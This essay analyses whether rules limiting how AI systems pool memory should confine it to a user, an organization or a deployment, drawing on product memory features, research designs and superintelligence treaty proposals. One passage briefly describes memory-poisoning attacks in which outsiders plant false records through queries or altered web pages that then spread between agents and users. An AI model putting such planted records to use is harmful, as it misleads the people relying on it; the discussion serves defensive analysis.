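# Where to draw the boundary around AI memory: user, organization or deployment

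## What AI memory is and what a rule confining it would say

An artificial intelligence (AI) system's memory is anything it keeps from earlier interactions that can change its later behaviour. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has no such memory of its own. It reads text, produces more text, and carries nothing over to the next conversation. Companies that build products on these models add memory outside the model, so that a support assistant can recall a customer's last complaint and a coding assistant can recall how a team likes its files arranged.

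Someone has to decide whose conversations feed an AI system's memory and whose work that memory may influence. This is usually a matter of product design or data protection, but it also becomes a matter of AI governance if memory lets a system get better at its work without anyone training a new model. A government that wanted to slow that kind of improvement might let a system remember what it learns from one user but forbid it to pool what it learns from many. Such a rule needs a unit of confinement, which is the set of people and running copies of the system that may share a memory. The unit could be a person, an organization, or a deployment, meaning one configured application with all its running copies.

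### The forms memory takes

A model works from a context, which contains its instructions, the user's messages and any files the user has attached. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools over many steps. It treats the context as working memory that disappears when the model finishes. Even a model whose context can hold a year of chat history needs another program to save that history and supply it.

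The simplest way to carry information between conversations is a stored note, a short text record that the system writes during or after one conversation and reads in a later one. Retrieved documents are read in a similar way. Software searches a collection for passages relevant to the request and adds them to the context. The collection is usually a fixed body of text that people have chosen, so Ding and colleagues leave such systems out of their survey's core. A collection becomes memory once the system starts writing to it, as when an AI edits the company wiki that it also consults.

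A skill library holds procedures or code that an agent loads when a task calls for them. Voyager, an agent for the game Minecraft, built up an open-ended skill library as it played. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that facts and skills can both be stored as text, although a skill may condense several past attempts. The agent carries out a faulty skill with whatever tools it has, whereas a wrong fact misinforms it.

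Finally, experience can be stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller body of text, can use a month of conversations to adjust the weights slightly, and the change affects everyone who uses the model afterwards. Lin and colleagues describe an intermediate case, MemT-1.0, in which each new item alters a matrix of numbers while the trained weights stay fixed. An auditor can simply read a note, but to correct a fact in such a matrix, the auditor would first need evidence of which updates produced it.

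### One fact in a firm of 2,000

A hypothetical firm helps to distinguish the units. Its 2,000 employees work in 40 teams, and all of them use an assistant with one company-wide memory. Each team has a wiki, which an AI system edits. A planning system of 12 agents draws up schedules and budgets. The agents coordinate through a scratchpad, a store that all 12 read and write. A customer-service deployment of 5,000 instances, or running copies, answers the firm's customers.

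A buyer in the purchasing team tells the assistant that she thinks a supplier no longer takes orders after noon on Thursdays. Her message stays in the model's context for the rest of the conversation. When she closes the window, the software around the model prompts it to save anything worth keeping, and the model writes a note: "Supplier's order deadline is Thursday noon." The note omits her uncertainty. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, stored notes also sometimes stated a claim more confidently than the user had, and the agents relied on the claim less once the experimenters had edited the notes.

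The software stores the note with a date, the buyer's name and an embedding, which is a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. Three weeks later, an engineer on another team asks the assistant to order parts before the weekend. The software computes an embedding for his request, finds the buyer's note among the nearest matches, and pastes it into the context of his conversation. The assistant reads the note and places the order on Wednesday.

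The firm could have kept the buyer's note from the engineer by drawing a boundary in either of two places. It could have given each employee a separate store, so that the engineer's search never touched the buyer's notes, or it could have kept one store and filtered the search by the name on each note. The filter works only as long as the name stays attached, and memory systems constantly rework what they hold. If the assistant had condensed thirty notes from a dozen people into a page on purchasing deadlines, it would be unclear whose page it was. The buyer could ask the firm to delete her note, but Ding and colleagues warn that systems commonly delete the original and leave its content in summaries and embeddings. If the firm had fine-tuned the model on that month's conversations, there would be no separate record left in the model to filter.

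Ding and colleagues define scope as the users, tasks, tools, time windows or groups that may draw on an item. They propose that no operation on a memory should silently widen its scope. The page on deadlines meets this rule only if it takes the narrowest scope among its thirty sources, and then hardly anybody may read it. The systems they survey tend to avoid this problem by fixing categories or roles in advance, so they have no procedure for moving an item when there is good reason to.

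### Users, organizations and deployments

The user is the person whose request the system is carrying out, such as the buyer, the engineer, or a customer with a broken router. Accounts identify users imperfectly, since two clerks may share a login and one consultant may have three.

The organization is the body that people belong to and act for, here the firm. Cloud software suppliers use the word "tenant" for one customer's partition of a shared service. The firm would normally be a single tenant of its assistant's supplier, but a corporate group with three subsidiaries might hold one tenancy or three. The number depends on the group's contracts, which may not match how its people work.

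The developer trains the model, and the operator configures and runs it. A deployment is one configured application run by one operator, and an instance is one running copy with its own context. The 5,000 customer-service instances have the same weights and instructions. At any moment they differ only in their current conversations and in the memory each can access.

The firm is one organization with 4 deployments (assistant, wiki editor, planning system, customer service), 40 teams and 2,000 employees, and every customer is a further user. These units do not fit neatly inside one another. Customers use its customer service system without belonging to the firm, and the buyer may use the assistant, the wiki and the planning system in one morning. A rule that confined memory to the deployment would let the assistant pool the experience of all 2,000 employees but forbid it to pass the buyer's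 own preferences to the planning system.

### The per-user rule

The strictest of the candidate rules, measured by how few people may share a memory, reads as follows:

What a system keeps from its interactions with one person may change its later behaviour only when it is working for that same person.

"Keeps" covers every form of memory, including weights. A developer that trains a model on the conversations of a million users pools their experience, just as an operator does when it merges their notes. Drafters would have to specify whether a new model counts as the same system, since otherwise the rule would lapse with each release. The words "from its interactions" exclude whatever the system had before its first interaction, such as its original training and the staff handbook that the firm uploaded.

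The phrase "change its later behaviour" covers more than disclosure. In the example, the assistant breaks the rule by ordering on Wednesday, even if it never mentions the buyer or the deadline. To comply, it must give the engineer the same service it would have given if the buyer had never spoken.

The rule's scope depends on what "working for" means. The customer-service system answers customers, but the firm pays for it and sets its instructions. If the firm counted as the person served, the per-user rule would become a per-organization rule with no change in wording. The rule therefore treats the individual who makes the request as the person served. It restricts only the system, so the buyer may still tell the engineer about the deadline directly.

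| Memory in the firm | Who may share it now | What the per-user rule would do |
|---|---|---|
| Company-wide assistant memory | 2,000 employees | Split it into 2,000 separate memories |
| Team wikis | About 50 people each | Stop the AI from using what it learned from one member in its work for another |
| Planning scratchpad | 12 agents | Leave it whole if all 12 work for one person; otherwise divide it by person |
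| Customer-service memory | 5,000 instances and all their customers | Let notes on a customer follow that customer to any instance, and nobody else |

The last two rows show that the rule doesn't limit the number of instances. Twelve agents, or 5,000, may share everything they learn as long as they learn it from one person and use it for that person.

The word "confinement" comes from computer security. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson asked how a customer could give private data to a program owned by someone else without the program passing it to anyone but the customer. The first leak he lists is memory, because a program that keeps data between calls can give it to its owner when the owner next calls. Lampson therefore required a confined program to keep nothing from one call to the next. The per-user rule is a compromise, since it lets the program keep any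 data and relies on the data coming back to the right person. Restricting access to the memory store also leaves open what Lampson called covert channels, which are routes not built for communication, such as a program's effect on how busy the machine is.

### What a boundary could be for

Lampson was concerned with privacy, as are most people who ask what a chatbot remembers. A privacy boundary depends on what information reveals and who is entitled to it. Suppose the customer-service system learns that an older router needs a software update before a reset will work. Without names, the lesson reveals nothing about any customer, so there is no privacy reason to withhold it. In other cases, protecting privacy requires boundaries within a single user's memory. Someone who discusses an illness with an assistant may not want it to affect the assistant's help with a work presentation, but the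 per-user rule would allow that. Ding and colleagues cite an in-car assistant that draws such boundaries by restricting each stored preference to a declared category.

A boundary can also limit the spread of errors and of content that attackers plant. Lin and colleagues collect attacks in which an outsider gets a false record into an agent's memory just by sending it queries or by altering a web page that the agent reads. Such a record can then pass from agent to agent, from one user's memory into the organization's, and from one session to the next. The size of the unit matters a great deal because a false record in a company-wide memory can mislead 2,000 people, rather than the one person who uses a personal memory.

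This argument for small units has two weaknesses. First, a shared memory also spreads corrections. If the buyer had the deadline wrong, one colleague who knows better can correct it for the whole firm, whereas under the per-user rule each person would have to correct the assistant separately. Second, a boundary between users doesn't stop errors from spreading over time within one memory. Lin and colleagues describe a study of agents that distil new skills from old ones. Removing only the original harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing all the skills derived from them recovered more, but not all.

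A rule might also aim to limit how fast a deployed system improves, in which case the amount of experience pooled in one place matters. If each of the 5,000 customer-service instances handled 20 conversations a day, the deployment would gather 100,000 a day, while a customer who writes in once a month would supply 12 a year. A rule meant to slow improvement would have to block the router lesson, even though it is true and impersonal, because it makes the system better at its job for every later customer. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much pooling adds, which researchers can measure. The per-user rule serves this aim only indirectly, because it limits how many people's experience is pooled and not how much experience. A single engineer with 5,000 instances working for her could still pool everything they learned.

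Whoever writes the rule therefore has to decide its purpose before choosing whether to confine memory to a user, an organization or a deployment. Someone who cares only about privacy will let the router lesson through, and someone worried about errors will let it through after a check. Only someone who wants to slow the system down has a reason to block it outright.

### What published proposals restrict

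The natural place to look for a proposed rule like this is in plans to prevent superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every mental task, because the people behind these plans worry most about AI improvement.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of extinction from AI. Their main limit is on the computation used in a training run, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The agreement would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs alone. Inspectors would monitor AI chips to tell whether they are training new models or running existing ones (inference).

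An assistant that keeps notes writes and reads them entirely during inference. Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement focuses on preventing training, and they acknowledge that controls on inference would require more invasive measures. They also name future innovations that make much better use of inference or fine-tuning as a major risk to the agreement. Memory that lets a system learn on the job could well be such an innovation. Their separate restrictions on research might apply to someone inventing a better memory method, but would not determine who may share the notes.

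*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, has the same upper limit and adds a lower one of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, meaning any training run after the first. Its definitions are more exact, so one can check them against each form of memory. *Article II*, on the same site, defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" and lists fine-tuning as an example, so memory in the weights falls under the treaty. The article's definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes methods that do not change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting. Notes, retrieved documents and skill files all reach the model as part of its prompt, so they seem to fall outside the treaty. MemT-1.0's matrix could go either way, because the article defines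 parameters broadly, as specifications of how information propagates through a network.

Even memory in the weights could go unreported if each update were small. Suppose the firm fine-tuned a model of 70 billion parameters every night on 100 million tokens (word fragments) of conversation, or 50,000 per employee. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, one night would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than half a percent of the reporting threshold. A year of this would take about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is over the threshold. *If Anyone Builds It* does not specify whether a year of nightly updates counts as one training run or 365.

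The treaty does define a unit carefully, but the unit is hardware. A covered chip cluster is any set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips belong to the same cluster, regardless of who owns them, if they are in the same place, if the links between their host machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if someone has networked them to work together. *If Anyone Builds It* adds a clause that bars states from evading the definition by splitting up or reassigning chips.

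A drafter of memory rules could borrow the idea of defining a unit by connection, and the clause against splitting. The bandwidth test would be no use. Chips that train a large model together need heavy traffic between them, which an inspector can look for, but systems that pool their notes need very little. If each of the firm's employees generated 20 notes of 200 characters every working day, a year's notes would total about 2 gigabytes. They would cross a 25-gigabit link in under a second, and an ordinary 100-megabit office line in less than three minutes.

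In October 2024, the campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan that starts with national measures meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, then proposes international institutions, and finally a science of controllable AI. One of its safety conditions, that no AI should improve other AIs, is more relevant to memory than any limit on training. In a forum discussion, a critic called this condition either too unpopular to implement or too weak to be useful. A co-author replied that it applies only to "found systems", meaning those found by mathematical optimization rather than written by humans. Another reader asked whether that definition covered nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT. A note that an assistant writes for its own later use fits neither category, because no human wrote it and no optimization process found it.

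ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*, which came later, lists policies that would ban the deliberate development of superintelligence, prohibit precursors such as automated AI research and hacking, and introduce licences for advanced AI. Companies would also have to demonstrate, before running an AI, that it will not use forbidden capabilities. That requirement fits poorly with memory, because the demonstration would take place before the system has learned anything from its users.

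None of these limits, definitions and policy lists has a clause on memory. Where they address learning after deployment, they address changes to the weights, and they apply to training runs, chip clusters and states. The per-user rule is therefore an extrapolation that applies the concern behind these plans to a kind of learning they mostly leave alone. It starts with the individual so that anyone who prefers to draw the boundary at the team, the firm or the deployment can be asked what the wider boundary gains and what it lets through.

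## The case for confining memory to one user

When a memory comes from one person and affects only her, it is clear whose consent is needed. The buyer knows what she told the assistant and can decide whether it should act on that next week. Once the firm pools her notes, her consent no longer covers everyone involved. The engineer whose order depends on her note never agreed to rely on it and may not know that he does.

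The user is also the best person to check the memory. She can read a few dozen notes about her own suppliers and habits in minutes and see which are wrong. Nobody in the firm could do that for notes on 2,000 people's work. Deletion is simpler because she can remove her own page without consulting anyone, whereas a dozen people may disagree about whether to remove a page condensed from all their notes.

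Someone who wants to slow AI improvement will care more about how much material an assistant can learn from, and one person can only have so many conversations. If the buyer read the assistant's replies for eight hours a day at 250 words a minute, she would get through 120,000 words, and few people would try. Her experience is also narrow, so an assistant that learns only from her mostly gets better at purchasing and at dealing with her. A regulator could impose this limit on quantity without choosing a number or counting anything. But it holds only while a person is doing the reading, and an agent that works overnight on her behalf can gather far more.

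The rule has a practical advantage as well, which is that the largest AI companies have already built much of what it needs.

### How ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot scope memory

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all attach their assistants' personal memory to an individual account, even when an employer pays for it. OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)* says that ChatGPT Business members cannot transfer memories to one another, even within the same workspace. Anthropic gives each Claude user a separate memory and divides it further by project, as it explains in *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Microsoft keeps the memories of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software, in a hidden folder of each user's mailbox. A firm that wanted one memory for all its employees would need a different feature or product.

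Administrators can turn memory off in Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot. On Claude's business plans, memory stays off until an owner of the organization's account turns it on, and turning it off permanently deletes every member's memories. Owners cannot view or edit a member's individual memories, but the data exports that administrators can make include them. Turning memory off in ChatGPT Business also deletes members' saved memories. Copilot's memory is on by default. Microsoft lets administrators search, export and delete a user's memories, but not restrict what kinds of information Copilot remembers. In its guide for administrators, Microsoft says that memory actions leave no entries in the audit log, but in a newer post on security it describes log entries for memory updates, so it may have added them after writing the guide.

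An employer can delete, and sometimes read, a memory that serves only one employee, so confining memory to one user does not put that user in charge of it.

Consent is also looser in practice than the argument for it suggests. ChatGPT's first memory feature, from 2024, relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip. OpenAI writes in *Dreaming* that in 2025 it added a background process that draws on many past chats without such a request, and that it has since built its main memory system on that process. Anthropic asks for more specific consent for sensitive topics such as health or religion, which Claude stores only if the user opts in, even where the employer allows it.

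Products also differ in how much of their memory a user can inspect. Anthropic lists everything Claude remembers by topic, and the user can read, edit or delete each one. ChatGPT shows a summary, but OpenAI warns in *Memory in ChatGPT* that the summary leaves things out. The sources below a reply may not show everything that shaped it either. To remove a fact from ChatGPT, a user has to delete the saved memory, the chat in which the fact first came up, and any copy in a file or connected app. If the user deletes only the chat, ChatGPT may still remember the fact, and so may Claude.

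These products depart furthest from the per-user rule in training. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from a personal ChatGPT account to improve its models if the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on, and other users then get the improved models too. OpenAI does not train on business customers' content by default, so an employee's work account may comply with the per-user rule when her personal account does not.

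### Proposals that keep memory with the user

These products separate one person's memory from other people's, but they also separate it from rival products. To remove the second barrier, *The Future of Personal AI* (Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, 2026) proposes a Human Context Protocol, under which each person would govern a single store of memories that many AI applications could query. An application would present a token showing what the user had allowed it to see. The software managing the store would check the token, select the few entries relevant to the task and log the access. The user could withdraw permission at any time.

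The report gives the example of Alice, who moves from one mathematics app to another and lets the new one see only her mathematics record and learning preferences. The record shows that she confuses inverses with reciprocals, so the new app can start with that confusion. The app also writes her progress back to her store.

Stanford HAI argues from privacy, portability and users' control over their own data. It worries that people will find it hard to leave whichever company holds the fullest picture of them. It treats lack of personal context as the main thing holding assistants back, and does not argue for limiting what AI can do. The protocol would control what an application receives more tightly than what the application does next. Alice's new app might learn from thousands of pupils which hint best clears up her mistake, and use that hint with the next pupil who makes it. The per-user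 rule would forbid that. Stanford HAI lists restrictions on secondary use among the safeguards still needed, but does not develop them in detail.

A different design comes from people who think that AI systems may have interests of their own and should be able to choose their work. It combines a private memory for each user with a common core that keeps learning. Every job starts from the latest core and that user's private history. Before the system adds a lesson to the core, it shows the user the original memory beside an anonymous, general version. The user can approve the general version, change it or refuse, and silence counts as refusal. However, the user cannot wipe the private memory, so the design gives up one of the main attractions of confining memory to one user.

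The argument for this design also rests on privacy and the welfare of the AI, and the design would do little to limit capability. Even if only one customer in a hundred agreed to share anything, the router lesson would still reach everybody, because only one customer has to approve it. Anyone who wants per-user memory in order to slow AI down needs a separate argument, since neither proposal includes one.

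### When there is no single user

If eight clerks in the firm's warehouse share a login to save on subscriptions, the assistant builds one memory from all eight, and a rule that confines memory to one account would permit this. The firm could verify identity by giving each clerk an account and a badge to sign in with, but that would cost seven more subscriptions, and a clerk could still use a colleague's unlocked screen. Verifying members of the general public would mean collecting identity documents from people who now sign up with an email address, an odd requirement for a privacy rule. Treating the account holder as the user costs less. This does little harm when eight clerks share a login but would defeat the rule if 800 did, so a drafter who chose it would also have to limit account sharing.

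The per-user rule would allow memories from one person's separate accounts to mix. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), ChatGPT's phone apps now let people stay signed in to two accounts with separate memories, which is more separation than the rule requires. If a consultant advises both the firm and its main competitor, the rule would let her assistant use in one job what it had learned in the other, and both clients would object. The best reply is to let an assistant carry memory over only when both the person and the account are the same. Current products mostly work this way already, unless someone deliberately merges accounts. But as a legal requirement, it would rule out the portability that Stanford HAI wants, and Alice would have to start again with each new app.

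Group chats are harder because several people make requests in one conversation. In *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI promised never to share anyone's personal memory with the others in the chat. A rule must also cover what the assistant remembers from the chat itself. Suppose the buyer, the engineer and a driver plan a delivery together. If each person's memory could keep only what that person had said, the engineer's might contain his "yes, fine" without the question he was answering. It would be better for the assistant to remember nothing and leave the participants with the transcript, although they would have to explain everything again next time. According to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, users have not been able to start new group chats since July 2026, but the same problem will arise in any product that lets people talk to an assistant together.

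Other people's experience can also enter a personal memory through the user's inbox. itelio's *(Updated) Enhanced Personalization via Communication Memory in Copilot* reproduces a Microsoft notice about summaries that Copilot builds from the emails, chats and meetings a user can access. Copilot stores these summaries privately for that user, so they seem to satisfy the per-user rule. Yet a manager whom everyone copies on their emails could end up with nearly a company-wide memory. A drafter could prevent this by extending the rule to everything the system reads, but then the assistant couldn't remember its own user's correspondence.

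In a household, there is no administrator to give each person an account. So far, companies have mainly responded with parental controls, such as letting a parent manage some of the memory settings on a teenager's linked ChatGPT account. This works if the teenager has an account, but not if the whole family talks to one shared device. The device could tell them apart by voice, but it would have to store voiceprints of children. Treating the household as one user would be simpler, and would hardly concern someone who wants to limit capability, because four people's experience is not much more than one person's. But if a teenager asked about contraception, the device could reveal this to their mother when she used it the next morning.

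Some accounts have no person behind them. Firms create service accounts so that software can sign in on its own, for instance to sort invoices every night. Read strictly, the per-user rule would bar an AI system on such an account from remembering anything, so it might keep misreading the same supplier's invoices. The firm could name an employee as the user. She could inspect and delete the memory, but her consent would mean little because the memory wouldn't record her own experience. The firm could also name her as the user of 500 service accounts and pool their memories.

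Shared agents raise the opposite difficulty because they have more than one user. In *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI describes agents that a team builds once, uses together and improves over time. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents* adds that they have a persistent memory. Under the per-user rule, the agent would need a separate memory for each team member. The team would then lose much of the point of sharing the agent, because nobody would benefit from what it learned with a colleague.

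When agents delegate to other agents, the user can be hard to identify even when there is one. Suppose a buyer's agent hires a freight company's booking agent, which passes the paperwork to a customs agent. If each agent counts as the next one's user, 2,000 people at a firm would be treated as one user when a single agent places all their orders. It would be better to trace every request back to the person who started it, by having each agent pass on a signed token that identifies that person. But the customs agent's operator would then learn who ordered the goods, which it does not need to know. A pseudonym would hide the buyer's name, but the operator could not tell whether it stood for one buyer or fifty. Tracing also does not help when an order combines requests from twelve buyers.

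Delegation also removes the natural limit on one person's experience. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced dots, agents that keep working between conversations. If the buyer had fifty such agents, each processing 4,000 words an hour, they would get through more than 33 million words in a week, which is more than she could read in a working year at 120,000 words a day. A per-user rule would let all fifty share what they learned. A cap on agents or on stored experience would restore the limit, but the cap would then account for most of the slowdown in improvement. I think this is the most serious weakness in the capability argument for a per-user rule, though it largely doesn't affect the privacy argument.

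### What the buyer and her colleagues could still do

Confining memory to one user would still let the buyer in the firm of 2,000 use much of what she needs. The assistant could remember her supplier's Thursday deadline, and the planning system and wiki editor could use that memory when working on her behalf, because the rule does not confine memory to one application. If the deadline moved to Wednesday, she could correct it once for all three.

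If memory were confined to one user, a customer-service system could remember how a customer's router was repaired but not use that to help the next customer. A technician who read the conversation could still add the fix to the staff handbook, which every instance could consult, because the rule restricts only the system. The firm's service would improve only as fast as its technicians noticed what worked and wrote it down, which might be acceptable to someone who wants to slow AI improvement.

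The engineer could still miss the supplier's deadline if the buyer forgot to mention it. When the engineer left the firm, her successor could not inherit what the assistant had learned from her, although the firm had paid for that time.

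## The case for the organization: company-wide memory and team knowledge bases

Employers expect to keep what their staff learn. They ask people to write down procedures, train their successors and answer colleagues' questions, and they usually own the work that employees produce on company time. Making the organization the unit of confinement would extend this to AI systems. The rule would read:

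What a system keeps from its work for one organization may change its later behaviour only when it is working for that same organization.

Without a shared memory, every assistant has to learn the same things separately. If each of the firm's 2,000 employees spent ten minutes teaching an assistant how the firm formats purchase orders, that would take 333 hours in total, and they would have to start again when the format changed. Sarah Levy, whose company Euno sells a common view of company data for AI systems, describes a similar problem in PYMNTS's *Euno Raises $23 Million to Give AI Agents Corporate Memory*. She says separate AI applications for invoicing and warehousing each develop their own glossary and rules, which employees have to keep updating by hand.

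The company is also responsible for what its assistant does. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. A company that pays for such errors has good reason to want a single shared memory, where it can correct each error once. But Air Canada would have owed the same money if its chatbot had kept a separate memory for each passenger, so liability is a better reason to make organizations responsible for following a memory rule than to let them pool all memory internally.

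The most practical argument is that cloud suppliers already keep each customer's data in a separate tenant. Google's *Workspace Intelligence*, a paper on the AI features of its office software, promises that everything the system infers about a customer stays within that customer's tenant. Competing firms both want this boundary and would complain if it failed. Nobody in the firm has a similar reason to keep the buyer's note about a supplier's deadline from the engineer.

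For someone who wants to slow AI improvement, restricting memory to each organization is a loose limit, but it rules out the largest pools of memory. A supplier with 10,000 business customers could not combine what its assistants learned from all of them.

### Searching documents under each reader's permissions

In April 2026, Google announced Workspace Intelligence, which lets its assistant, Gemini, draw on a firm's emails, chats, calendars and documents. Suppose the engineer asks Gemini when to order pump seals. The software interprets the question and plans searches across these sources. It uses embeddings to find passages with a similar meaning, and it consults a knowledge graph, a map of how the firm's people, files and projects are connected. If the first search finds too little, it searches again. It then scores and compresses the results to fit Gemini's context.

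The search covers only what the engineer could have opened himself. Gemini can use the deadline to answer him if the buyer put it in a document that the whole firm can read, but not if she only mentioned it in an email to her manager. The firm's existing sharing settings, including any chosen carelessly, therefore determine who benefits from whose knowledge.

Every source is on by default, but administrators can switch sources off for the whole firm or for one department. Google's *Control Workspace Intelligence for generative AI features* explains that if Drive, its file store, is switched off, Gemini can't search there, but employees can still ask about a specific file. The guide also says that students under 18 cannot use the feature but an adult's assistant can read files those students share, so people without the feature can still supply material for other people's answers.

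Android Authority's *Google turns Gemini into an all-knowing digital coworker with Workspace Intelligence* (2026) describes this as "institutional memory", but the system mostly searches documents that people wrote for one another. These documents start to work as AI memory when they include Gemini's own output. An employee might ask Gemini for a report on late deliveries and save it to Drive, where Gemini finds it a month later and builds on it.

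### Private and shared stores

*Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a design from the consulting firm Accenture that builds memory from notes the AI writes itself. The system tracks which users may call which agents and which agents may use which resources, such as databases, and both sets of permissions can change at any time. After each task, a language model turns the conversation into short fragments. The system permanently labels each fragment with its date, the user, the agents that helped produce it and the resources they used. A write policy then determines what goes into the user's private store and what goes into the shared one, and it can remove names or other sensitive details first.

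An agent *a* working for a user *u* at time *t* may read a shared fragment *m* only if

A(m) ⊆ A(u, t) and R(m) ⊆ R(a, t).

A(m) is the set of agents that helped produce the fragment, and A(u, t) is the set the user may call now. R(m) is the set of resources behind the fragment, and R(a, t) is the set the agent may use now. The user needs access to every agent in A(m), and the agent needs access to every resource in R(m).

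Suppose a purchasing agent wrote the note about the supplier's deadline after consulting the supplier database. The engineer cannot benefit from the note until the firm lets him call the purchasing agent and lets his own agent use the database. Once he has both permissions, he also gains access to shared notes written before then. If the firm withdraws permission, he loses access to them all.

Rezazadeh and colleagues tested the design with simulated users. In one experiment, five users asked questions about 609 news articles through six specialist agents. When half the questions overlapped between users, shared memory cut calls to the article databases by up to 61% compared with separate memories, but accuracy was only slightly higher. In another test, with four business roles and 200 invented queries, sharing again reduced calls, but the researchers had no correct answers to check the replies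 against. In a third test, accuracy rose as the researchers granted permissions and fell as they withdrew them.

These results support sharing as a way to avoid repeated work, but provide little evidence about whether it makes an assistant better. The savings depend on people asking similar questions. Two buyers probably ask similar questions far more often than a buyer and a lorry driver, so sharing within a single team might provide much of the benefit.

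A summary, like the page on purchasing deadlines, inherits the restrictions of every note behind it. *AIM* (Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft, proposes a simpler design in which a language model marks each memory as private or public to all users. Under its instructions, team deadlines and announcements are public, while health and personal preferences are private. The model chose the right label 96.0% of the time on synthetic conversations. If the firm's employees generated 40,000 notes a day, the same error rate would produce 1,600 wrong labels a day, hiding some useful notes and exposing some private ones.

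### Training a model for one customer

Engram (2026), a start-up founded by AI researchers from Stanford, Berkeley and Cornell, puts an organization's knowledge into a model's weights. It turns a team's documents, conversations with AI agents and feedback into training material. It then trains an adapter, a small set of additional weights that changes how an existing model behaves. The adapted model can answer some of the team's questions without searching.

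One of the methods behind this is Cartridges, academic work led by Engram's co-founder Sabri Eyuboglu. Stanford HAI's *Offline studying shrinks the cost of contextually aware AI* describes a Cartridge as a compact memory module that represents a body of text. The system generates conversations about the text, then trains the module to reproduce the answers the model would give with the full text in its context. Cartridges matched the full text's performance on difficult benchmarks with 38.6 times less computer memory, according to the Cartridges paper's abstract, quoted in Amplify Partners' *Memory augmented neural networks for retrieval and continual learning*.

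Engram goes further, claiming that its models match or beat the best general models while using up to 100 times fewer tokens. In the same press release, a co-founder of Notion, which is testing the models, reports nearly the quality of the best models with about ten times fewer tokens. These claims come from the seller, a partner and, in Amplify's case, an investor. A firm could save a lot of money even if only Notion's figure held up.

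Training also makes permissions harder to apply. Google's software can check whether the engineer may open a payroll file before searching it, but an adapter trained on that file doesn't store it as a separate record that can be withheld from him. The firm would have to leave payroll files out of the training data or train separate adapters for people with different permissions.

Engram trains for teams, but its founders are also open to training for individuals. When the hosts of Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* asked why Engram trained for a workspace and not an individual, chief executive Dan Biderman replied, "Either is fine for us." He explained that teams have collected more material over the years and are more disciplined about it.

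### When a wiki becomes memory

A team wiki is a document if only people write it and memory if the AI edits it on its own. A page that the AI drafts and an employee approves is harder to classify.

Approval matters a great deal to someone worried about errors, provided the employee checks each draft. A team leader who receives three drafts a day can phone the supplier about the Thursday deadline, but if she receives 200, she will probably approve them all without checking. Approval matters less to someone who wants to slow AI improvement, because it changes only the pace at which the page combines what the system learned from many people. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats choosing which candidate memories become lasting institutional knowledge as a kind of selection. If that is right, the team leader is steering what the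 system learns, and the page she approves should count as memory.

The format of a page doesn't determine whether it counts as AI memory. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) proposes workspaces that store task specifications, tool settings and generated code, but never transcripts. Such a workspace looks like a folder of documents, yet a colleague who loads it gets an assistant that already has instructions for the task. Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) classes notes, wikis and skill files as "text memory". Engram found that training models to use a fixed set of notes raised their accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points, so even a page that never changes can become more useful to a system trained to use it.

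A drafter could distinguish memory from documents by who wrote the text. Anything a system wrote from its interactions would remain memory even after approval, and anything a person wrote would be a document. An employee could turn memory into a document by rewriting it, but few would rewrite thousands of pages.

Drawing the boundary around the organization avoids most of this difficulty, because employees may share both documents and memory. Whether a page counts as a document or as memory matters only when it leaves the firm, for instance if the firm sends its AI-written troubleshooting guide to a supplier whose own AI uses it. Under a per-user rule, it would matter every time someone's assistant opened a colleague's page.

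### Team, subsidiary or group

A team is the smallest unit that could keep most of the savings from overlapping work. But people belong to several teams, managers reorganize teams, and an outsider can't easily tell where one ends. A registered company is easier to identify. But if the firm belonged to a group whose three subsidiaries shared one purchasing department, drawing the boundary around each company would split that department's memory in three. Drawing it around the group would keep the department's memory whole, but would also let a group that owned a bank and an airline combine memory from both.

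The registered company is probably the best default boundary because a regulator can look it up. Drafters would still need a test, like those in tax and competition law, for when closely connected companies count as one.

Even one company may need boundaries inside it. *LAB* (Pereyra and Grupen, 2026) describes a synthetic law firm with 46 clients, 266 matters and 9,288 files, which the legal AI company Harvey built with Engram to test how well agents use a firm's knowledge. The organization rule would let a firm's agents pool everything, but a real law firm has to keep each client's secrets from its other clients. The rule can therefore only set an outer limit, and a firm's other duties may require narrower limits within it.

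The outer limit has a serious gap when a company's product is the assistant. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT works for OpenAI when it talks to the public, just as the customer-service system works for the firm. The rule would then let OpenAI pool everything its personal users taught ChatGPT. A drafter could close the gap by specifying that an assistant works for the customer whenever she chooses the task. ChatGPT would then keep a separate memory for each user, while the router-support system would still work for the firm. A bank's assistant that handles both complaints and holiday planning would need a separate memory for each.

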